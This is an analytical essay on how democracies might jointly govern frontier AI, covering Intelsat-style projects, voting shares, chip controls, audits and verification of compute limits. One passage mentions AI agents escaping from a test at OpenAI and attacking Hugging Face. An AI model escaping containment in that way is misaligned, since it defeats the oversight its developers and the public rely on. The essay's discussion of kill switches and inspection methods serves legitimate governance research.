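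Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to represent the United States. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. The members paid for its satellites and owned them jointly. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies competed for the contracts to build it.

Each country's votes depended on how much it would use the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within a country, such as those between California and Hawaii, which helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. The agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so the other members could not outvote it. But fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so Washington had to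 persuade some Europeans. If the members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States lost its majority because it had promised in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a poor deal at first in the hope of a better one. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the network. COMSAT also lost management of the system, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks. By then the United States had got the type of satellite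 it wanted. Rival satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. The note is tentative, and by its own account many of its details are probably wrong. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the reasoning is that allies can get most of the benefits of a joint project by influencing only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

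The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have essential parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Other countries could buy shares. Companies worth more than $1 trillion, such as Anthropic, could also buy shares but would get no votes.

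The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 23% would be offered for sale in stages. The last 10% would go free to countries that agree not to train frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would get about 1%, although it has four times as many people as the United States.

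Members would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. That limit is ten times the threshold in the American bills, and the project could change it as algorithms improved. An approved company would have to let inspectors confirm that its model was not learning to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

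The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The aim is a lead big enough to let the project slow down when the work becomes dangerous. Forethought accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the eight smaller founders would owe at least $150 billion for a run of that size.

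Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other eight founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This would give allies more control than NATO's nuclear arrangements did, which gave them a veto over the weapons on their own soil but no say over the rest.

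Encryption protects a model's weights better in storage than in use, because chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model. Once six founders had unlocked a model for a data centre in Virginia, American soldiers could seize the building while the model was running. The kill switches are meant to deter this, but engineers who control the building might be able to disconnect them.

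### Who could outvote whom?

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting what values the AI may have, releasing a model or its weights, and amending the treaty. Starting a training run is not one of them, but the allies could try to set conditions for training runs in the project's safety policy, which also needs two-thirds of the votes.

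The table assumes that countries have bought all the shares on sale, that the free shares carry votes, and that the eight smaller founders have equal holdings.

| Who votes yes | Votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes | Two-thirds of votes and six founders |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
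| The United States and five other founders | 61.4% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The same six, plus other countries with 6% | 67.4% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and every country that is not a founder | 85% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The allies could only advise on ordinary decisions. To block a major decision by votes alone, opponents would need about 34 of the 48 percentage points that the United States doesn't hold. The eight smaller founders have only 15 points between them, so they could not block one that way. The requirement that six founders agree helps them much more, because any four of them could block a major decision with only 7.5% of the votes.

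They would need that protection most at the beginning. Until somebody bought the 23% on sale, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would hold 67.5% of those votes, just over two-thirds. The same would be true if companies bought the whole 23%. If the free shares carried no votes either, which the draft treaty leaves unclear, the American share of the votes would be 78%.

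Yet Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes, which could let the United States rewrite the treaty alone on the first day. The obvious fix is to add the founders' requirement to the text. Intelsat's rule was also safer, because it required a fixed share of votes from other members in addition to the American ones.

The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Those terms could disappoint the allies. In 1964 they could expect to catch up with the United States, but AGI might make the leading country more dominant. Forethought concedes that the United States would then have less reason to give up influence. Allies should therefore try to have the first agreement set the eventual cap on American votes.

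### Other projects under public control

Bengio prefers a network of laboratories to a single project. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution partly modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The most restrictive plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), would allow only one organisation in the world to develop advanced AI.

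| | Who owns it? | Who votes? | Who may use the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network | Independent non-profit laboratories | Democracies, through a joint body that sets the rules | Members' security agencies for defence; everyone for safe applications |
| CERN for AI | A European public body | Member governments; companies only advise | The public, licensed companies or online customers, depending on the danger |
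| MAGIC | The countries that sign its treaty | Its members, under rules still to be written | All members, once a result has passed safety checks |

Bengio's laboratories would develop AI to defend people against "rogue" AI that nobody controls. He wants several laboratories so that if one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have equally powerful systems. Governments would provide most of the money but would have to let the laboratories work independently. The rules would also forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance.

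This deals with the danger of seizure better than Intelsat for AGI does, because no country would host half of everything. But defensive AI would have to be at least as capable as the AI it was defending against, so governments would be paying for several frontier laboratories that could not earn money the way OpenAI does.

Bengio has since joined a more commercial plan. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, build competitive models together. They say 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Many of these researchers presumably work for American companies now, so the project would have to persuade them to return.

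Compute is a bigger problem. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. Abecassis and colleagues projected that in 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the chip cluster for it would cost $20.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that. But a company also needs many experiments and other runs to stay at the frontier, and Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments suggest that the total cost is much higher. The memo itself says that the group would probably have to invest far more to keep up.

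CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The founders would be countries from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. A board of national politicians would set strategy, and managers would make the daily decisions. Major changes could require supermajorities of both the full members and the founders. The Centre for Future Generations recommends a type of EU body called a joint undertaking because it is quick to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing project, took this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed.

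The institution would publish its safer models for anyone to download, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and keep the weights of the most dangerous to itself while selling access online. Europe would get a model that the US government could not switch off, but it would have no power over other developers, so it could not stop a training run in California. The EU's existing programmes are more modest, and Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that they fall far short of what Europe needs.

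MAGIC would stop those other developers. Its members would ban anyone outside the consortium from training a model with more than about 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. MAGIC would first try to build safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable ones only if it succeeded. Its staff would work at one guarded site, perhaps in Singapore, on computers cut off from the internet.

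*Taking control* (2023) probably overstates the case when it says that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of AI, since MAGIC's designers, Hausenloy and colleagues, suggest that China could be one of its main sponsors. A monopoly that includes the leading rivals is more like the Baruch Plan than an alliance of democracies, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed whether such a monopoly is politically possible. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think it is too early to tell whether an international monopoly would be more feasible than non-proliferation or an agreement based on verification.

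### Could shares stand in for votes?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving companies in charge of AGI and letting governments, pension funds and individuals from any country, including rivals such as China, buy shares in them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. There could be one AGI company or several. The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product or developing a more advanced model. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

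Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an American national project, which would leave out 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership would score between 0.90 and 0.92.

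A joint project does about as well as shares on this test. The nine founders of Intelsat for AGI have roughly 9% of the world's people, so the same calculation gives about 0.91 if all their citizens count equally. Forethought's plan would instead give Americans far more votes per person. But the comparison shows that Bostrom's argument works against national control and is much weaker against control shared by democracies.

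Votes also aren't always proportional to shares. To protect a company's mission, Bostrom suggests several classes of share, which might carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose a company has 900 shares of the first class, 99 of the second and one of the third. The owner of that single share would have 1,000 of the 2,890 votes, or 35%. If the public held the 900 ordinary shares, it would own 90% of the company but have only 31% of the votes, and could be outvoted on most decisions. Giving the special shares to elected governments might be a good arrangement, but the public's control would then come through those governments rather than through its own shares.

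Under the order of June 2026, a foreign government that owned a fifth of Anthropic would have kept its share of the profits, but its citizens would still have lost access to Fable 5. To guard against this, Bostrom proposes putting data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments keys that could together shut down the American ones. Those safeguards might deter the US government, but they would require negotiations much like those for a joint project, and the main advantage of Bostrom's plan is that it can start without any.

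Shares are better at spreading profits than at giving the people at risk a say, because people who own none can't vote, however much an AI system endangers them. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that most realistic alternatives would give them even less influence. He also accepts that shareholding is only half of a governance system and that governments have to write the safety rules.

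### Speed, leaks and seizure

Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could move as fast as a company. Forethought would let the United States make ordinary decisions alone, which would speed up the project by reducing the allies' role. Setting up the project could also be slow. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree after Congress created COMSAT. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall to an eighth during talks of that length. Governments would therefore do well to agree on the ban on training outside the project before negotiating shares.

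Secrets would be harder to keep, because people from many countries would work on the project, some perhaps with diplomatic immunity. Bostrom points out that CERN avoids this problem because its physicists have little that a spy would want. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it. But Soviet spies still obtained its secrets, and their success is a better guide to what an AI project would face. Forethought proposes giving full access only to a few trusted founders. That would help, but the other members would be paying for a system they couldn't inspect.

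Splitting the work among several places makes the AI harder to seize but easier to steal. Under Bengio's plan, a coup in one country would leave the other laboratories working, but a thief would only need to break into one. The encrypted weights in Forethought's plan are a reasonable compromise, but the kill switches are riskier. If one leader could use them alone, a hacker who stole that leader's codes could shut down a system that hospitals in nine countries depended on.

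Bostrom describes a safer version, in which data centres keep running as long as enough countries send them a coded message. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six would have to stop sending before anything shut down. This protects well against a rogue government but is too slow to stop a runaway AI, so the project would also need an emergency stop.

A joint monopoly would also reduce competition. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Forethought would preserve a little competition by making companies bid for the work. Intelsat, which used competitive bidding, covered the world within five years while holding a near-monopoly, but competition in rich countries later forced it to cut prices. Less competition would matter less if the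 project used its lead to test its systems carefully, which is not guaranteed.

### Why would the companies and Washington agree?

Forethought hopes that larger training runs and government help in getting chips, electricity and building permits would attract the companies. Bostrom thinks they would rather run their own projects than do contract work, and he is probably right. A ban on independent frontier training would take away much of what investors in Anthropic thought they were buying when it listed its shares. Forethought would let such companies buy into the project but does not say whether anyone would compensate them. Congress could impose the ban anyway, but it would face years of lawsuits and lobbying.

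One argument for the United States to join is that it would give up little. It would keep a majority of the votes and half of the data centres, while other countries paid for nearly half of the project. It might find it easier to recruit foreign researchers who would not want to help one country dominate the world, and it could also secure its supply of chips.

According to Forethought, allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Withholding equipment is the most serious threat, because the United States depends on its allies far more for AI than it did for satellites. But it would work slowly, since American companies already own more than a million advanced chips, and the threat would weaken further if the United States built its own factories. Forethought also mentions selling chip-making machines to China instead,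 which would damage the lead that the project is supposed to create.

Forethought considers two views of AI that American leaders might hold when deciding whether to build it jointly. They might see AI as a major technology comparable to electricity, in which case the main attraction of a joint project would be sharing the cost. Or they might expect AI to improve itself so fast that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first view, but that a joint project is more likely if they hold the second, because both sides would make larger concessions to avoid disaster. That may be too optimistic about the United States, since a president who expected AI to bring that much power would also have the strongest reason to keep all of it.

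## How could democracies govern AI together without owning it?

Democracies could leave AI development to private companies and agree on binding rules for them, as they do for airlines and drug makers. They would not have to pay for a frontier laboratory or decide where to keep a shared set of weights. But most frontier companies are American, so the other democracies would need some way to make foreign companies obey. The main proposals rely on controlling either the supply of advanced chips or companies' access to customers.

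### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's scheme begins with national law. At first a company would only have to tell its government about a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to make a written case that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and eventually it might need permission to begin. Regulators would also set security standards, audit large data centres and decide whether the company could release the finished model. The security standards would be demanding. In 2024 no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

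The second institution is an International AI Agency, which would check that each country's rules met a common standard. It would grow out of the network of government institutes that already test AI models. The institutes would start with joint tests, then write common standards, and only later try inspecting data centres.

Third, a Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. Each chip would have a number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where they should be. Fourth, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded sites and gradually absorb the remaining projects. The partnership resembles the joint projects that Forethought and others propose. The first three institutions could work without it.

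These three parts depend on each other. The agency can't watch every company itself, so it needs competent national regulators. The chip agreement needs the agency to decide which countries qualify. The chip agreement also gives the national rules much of their force, because a company that broke them could lose the right to assemble enough compute for another training run.

The scheme should work fairly well against a country that imports its chips, but much less well against the United States. If the agency found American rules too weak, someone would have to stop Nvidia from supplying other American companies. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could refuse to deliver them, but it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. So Congress would have to choose to restrain American companies, and it has been slow to do so. State laws are moving slowly too. Illinois's compliance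 audits begin only in 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*.

### What would an atomic agency for AI do?

People who agree on little else have called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders proposed one for superintelligence in spring 2023 (Klein and Patrick 2024). In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

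Proposals for an international AI body can involve very different powers. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews seven models, each with its own function. The IAEA combines at least two functions, inspecting nuclear plants and helping countries use nuclear technology, but it can't shut down a reactor.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a much stronger arrangement. Above a certain amount of compute, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A national nuclear regulator is a better precedent for that power than the IAEA. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

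A weaker body could start sooner. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* points to the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone, but it publishes a list of countries with poor controls, and banks become wary of dealing with them. A similar list for AI could warn chip exporters and cloud companies about countries that place no limits on AI training. The list would put little pressure on the United States, for the same reason that Belfield's chip agreement wouldn't.

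### Is Chips for Peace a good bargain?

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the exchange more explicit. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier companies and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also limit access to chips and cloud computing for outsiders who might undermine the arrangement. The name comes from President Eisenhower's December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he promised to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while reducing its dangers.

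The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar exchange of peaceful technology for restraint. O'Keefe's version is fairer in one way, because the leading countries would have to restrain their own companies from the start, while the NPT's five nuclear powers made only a vague promise to disarm. But an NPT member can own its reactors and stockpile fuel, whereas a country that uses an American model over the internet would lose the technology as soon as Washington cut off access.

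Most countries would give up very little at present by accepting the restraint. Kenya, for example, couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so it would lose almost nothing by promising not to. France or South Korea would give up more, because their companies might hope to catch up.

Suppose access to American models is worth 10 a year to such a country, while its own weaker models would be worth 3 after costs. In a year with a sudden cut-off, relying on the American models would instead be worth -40, because hospitals and banks had come to depend on them. The country should accept the bargain only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 14% a year. The Fable 5 order of June 2026 probably raised many governments' estimates of that chance.

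The United States and its allies could instead offer chips, so that a country could run models in its own data centres. Chips would be more valuable to the country, but supplying them would also be more dangerous. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. A country could likewise use chips it had received for hospitals to train a forbidden model, although it would need an enormous number of them.

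The US government has already tried to ration chips by country. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, and Poland's government objected to being placed in the second. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still recommended tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from large markets, while removing most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. Offering chips in exchange for safety rules would face the same problem, and every extra condition would make Chinese chips more attractive once China has enough to export.

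### Selling only to those who accept audits

Countries without a chip industry can still decide what companies may sell to their citizens. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to use this authority together. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or market size to influence AI. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), LaForge and Orr propose that these states admit AI systems to their combined markets only after mandatory tests and independent audits. The states would also pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents.

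One country acting alone would have little effect. At a closed meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. But the European Union, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada together have an economy about as large as the United States'.

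If those markets provided 30% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $24 billion a year by refusing their terms, at its October rate of sales. It would almost certainly accept tests before release. A two-month wait would cost it much less, because most customers would keep paying for the older model, and one test that all five accepted would be cheaper than five separate ones. Companies have complied under less pressure. In March 2023, after Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew it from the country, then restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

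A company might instead sell those countries a different version. In 2024 Meta withheld a new Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Changing a filter for one market is cheap, but a second frontier training run is expensive. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies apply a strict market's rules worldwide when separate versions would cost too much. So a condition on how companies train their models would probably protect people everywhere, while a condition on the product might protect only customers in those five markets.

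Tests before release would also not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test inside OpenAI. To cover such cases, governments would have to allow products into their markets only from companies that let auditors examine all their frontier work, including models they never sell.

American regulators already do something similar with medicines. The Food and Drug Administration inspects factories in India and can block imports from those that fail. In late 2022 its inspectors found torn-up records at a factory that made about half of America's supply of cisplatin, a cancer drug. The factory stopped production, and American hospitals ran short. If the EU shut out a leading AI company, European hospitals and banks might have a similar problem. ECFR's *Capability club* estimates that the US and China together have around 90% of the world's supercomputing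 capacity, so middle powers could not quickly replace what they had banned.

A company is also most likely to refuse audits of training. It could say that foreign auditors would learn its trade secrets or endanger its model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could hardly claim that such access is impossible, but they might reject evaluators chosen by foreign governments. The US government could also forbid the companies to cooperate. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies.

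The global minimum tax shows how such a dispute might end. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15%, and the rules let countries collect the missing tax from a foreign company's local subsidiaries. IPS Journal blames the agreement's collapse on Trump's withdrawal in January 2025. The other governments could still have taxed American companies, but Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, and that June the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt those companies. Members of an AI coalition would be similarly tempted to make their own deals with a country that threatened retaliation.

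Competition between the companies would help the coalition. If OpenAI accepted the audits and Anthropic refused, OpenAI could take Anthropic's customers in all five markets. Refusing would be profitable only if nearly every leading company did it, so the same competition that makes it hard for one company to slow down alone would also discourage any one company from refusing.

Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that countries could also gain bargaining power by threatening to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricts access. That might get a country better terms on price and supply, but it conflicts with safety conditions, because a government's audits would mean little if it replaced an audited American model with an unaudited Chinese one.

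### Rules for both the United States and China

The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A treaty would need penalties if each country would gain by breaking it even while the other complied (a prisoner's dilemma), but would mainly need to reassure each about the other's compliance if both preferred mutual restraint (a stag hunt). The two governments may not have the same incentives.

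Democracies that govern AI together need to know what the others are doing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

In August they had called their approach a "rule-of-law model" and linked it to Canada's new AI strategy, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. The rule of law should bind officials as well as companies, and the June order fell short of that. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call this sort of improvised action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A Chinese statute would do less to reassure Americans, who would have to rely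 on the audits because China's courts don't overrule the Communist Party.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), say that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that has called for an international AI safety body since May 2023. By November 2026 she was also calling for a pause, saying that AI had "gone far enough", according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

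The international bodies they cite as precedents have very different powers. The World Health Organization can't enter a country without its consent, and in 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of how Covid-19 began. The OPCW can inspect chemical plants, and its members have since given it more power. In 2017 Russia used its veto at the UN to end an inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, while Üzümcü was still in charge, the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the culprits itself. Russia voted against but had no veto there. An AI agency would do well to copy that voting rule, although a great power might refuse to join an agency that could outvote it.

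### Who would appoint the inspectors?

A trillion-dollar company will try hard to influence an official who can stop its training runs. The companies might prefer to supervise themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI version of FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology, which could oversee an AI industry body in the same way.

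At the other extreme, *Article III* of the draft superintelligence treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give every member government a seat in a conference. The conference would set the budget, elect an executive council and consider compliance problems the council reported.

Most of the proposals leave some of these details open, so parts of the table are the most natural reading of each design.

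| Design | Who appoints the inspectors? | Who can overrule them? | How might companies capture them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | National regulators, with the agency checking their work | Each government, at the risk of losing chip imports | The agency also has to promote AI |
| Chips for Peace | Each member's own regulator | That country's courts and legislature | Governments favour their own companies |
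| Conditional market access | The importing governments, perhaps through a shared institute | Each government, for its own market | Companies offer data centres or early access in return for leniency |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | The agency's technical staff | The council and the conference | Companies lobby their governments, which vote |
| AI version of FINRA | The industry body | A government agency, if Congress creates one | Companies pay for the body and help to run it |

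The power to overrule inspectors matters as much as the power to appoint them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. This is a good rule for AI, because an accused government would need broad support to block an inspection. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that others would demand one in return.

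Governments can also get rid of inspectors they dislike. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country, as its agreement with the agency allowed. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, led a successful campaign to remove its first director-general, José Bustani. The US government complained about his management, but he said it disliked his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get his job back. An AI agency could protect itself by capping any one country's share of its budget and giving its director a single fixed term.

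Belfield's agency would both share AI's benefits and carry out inspections. This would give it the same conflict of interest as the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power while regulating it until Congress split it up in 1974. Governments could similarly have a separate body share AI's benefits, though poorer countries might then lose interest in the inspection agency.

There is good evidence on how to keep auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely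 to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund without choosing their auditors. But few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, so governments would have to train more auditors to have enough for a lottery.

A common test for AI models would save time and money but could also spread one regulator's mistake to every country. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane one day after the second crash, the EU after two days, and the United States after three. Each government in an AI coalition should therefore keep the right to refuse a model that has passed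 the common test.

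## Could anyone check that an AI agreement was being kept?

Governments could probably find a forbidden training run that used tens of thousands of chips, but they might easily miss one that used a few hundred. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and confirm that they are switched off, but they have a much harder time telling what working chips are doing without also learning a company's secrets.

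The most detailed plan for such inspections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

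### What the draft agreement would forbid

The draft would limit training in three ways:

- It would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Developers could not train an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations.

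The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American bills and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

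The draft would also restrict research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips, because such advances would undermine any limit on compute. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

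Finally, every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

### What inspectors would look for

| Question | Works now | Needs development | No good method yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Counting them, reading serial numbers and following new ones from the factory | Chips that prove their own location | Finding all the chips already sold |
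| Has each country declared its data centres? | Satellite photographs, power records and visits | Comparing a site's power use with its declared chips | Finding small or well-hidden sites |
| What are the chips running? | Confirming that they are off | Slow cables, repeated calculations and monitors built into chips | Checking everything that finished models do |
| Is there secret research? | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Regular interviews with researchers | Noticing a few people with a new idea |

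New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. The draft would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and an updated register every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report thousands of chips as scrap and use them at a secret site.

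Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Governments could require owners to report them, search sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. But the owner of a smuggled chip could refuse to install the software needed to reply.

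Once inspectors know which data centres exist, they can check whether the declared number of chips is right. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips should draw 140 megawatts. If it draws 170, it may have about 21,000 undeclared chips. But if the estimate is only accurate to within 5%, the owner could hide about 5,000 chips undetected, so inspectors would still have to go inside and count.

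*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends borrowing the IAEA's practice of having inspectors check a nuclear plant's design information. Cameras could then show whether anyone had moved chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Suppliers' documents might reveal an undeclared data centre, although a well-secured underwater one could be very hard to find.

The hardest thing to check is what the chips are running. Power use gives some clue whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that it is too coarse to check a ban on particular kinds of training. A more promising approach is for inspectors to require connections between chips that are too slow for training, since chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. This would be less reliable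 against reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and its developers adjust it according to which ones worked, because much of that computation looks like ordinary use.

Inspectors could also ask a company to declare each job its chips had run, then rerun a random sample to check whether the results matched. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. A company that later invented a training history would have trouble making it match the fingerprints.

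Monitors built into the chips would reduce the need for inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, they propose keeping inspectors at the data centres and having owners switch off any chips the inspectors can't check well enough.

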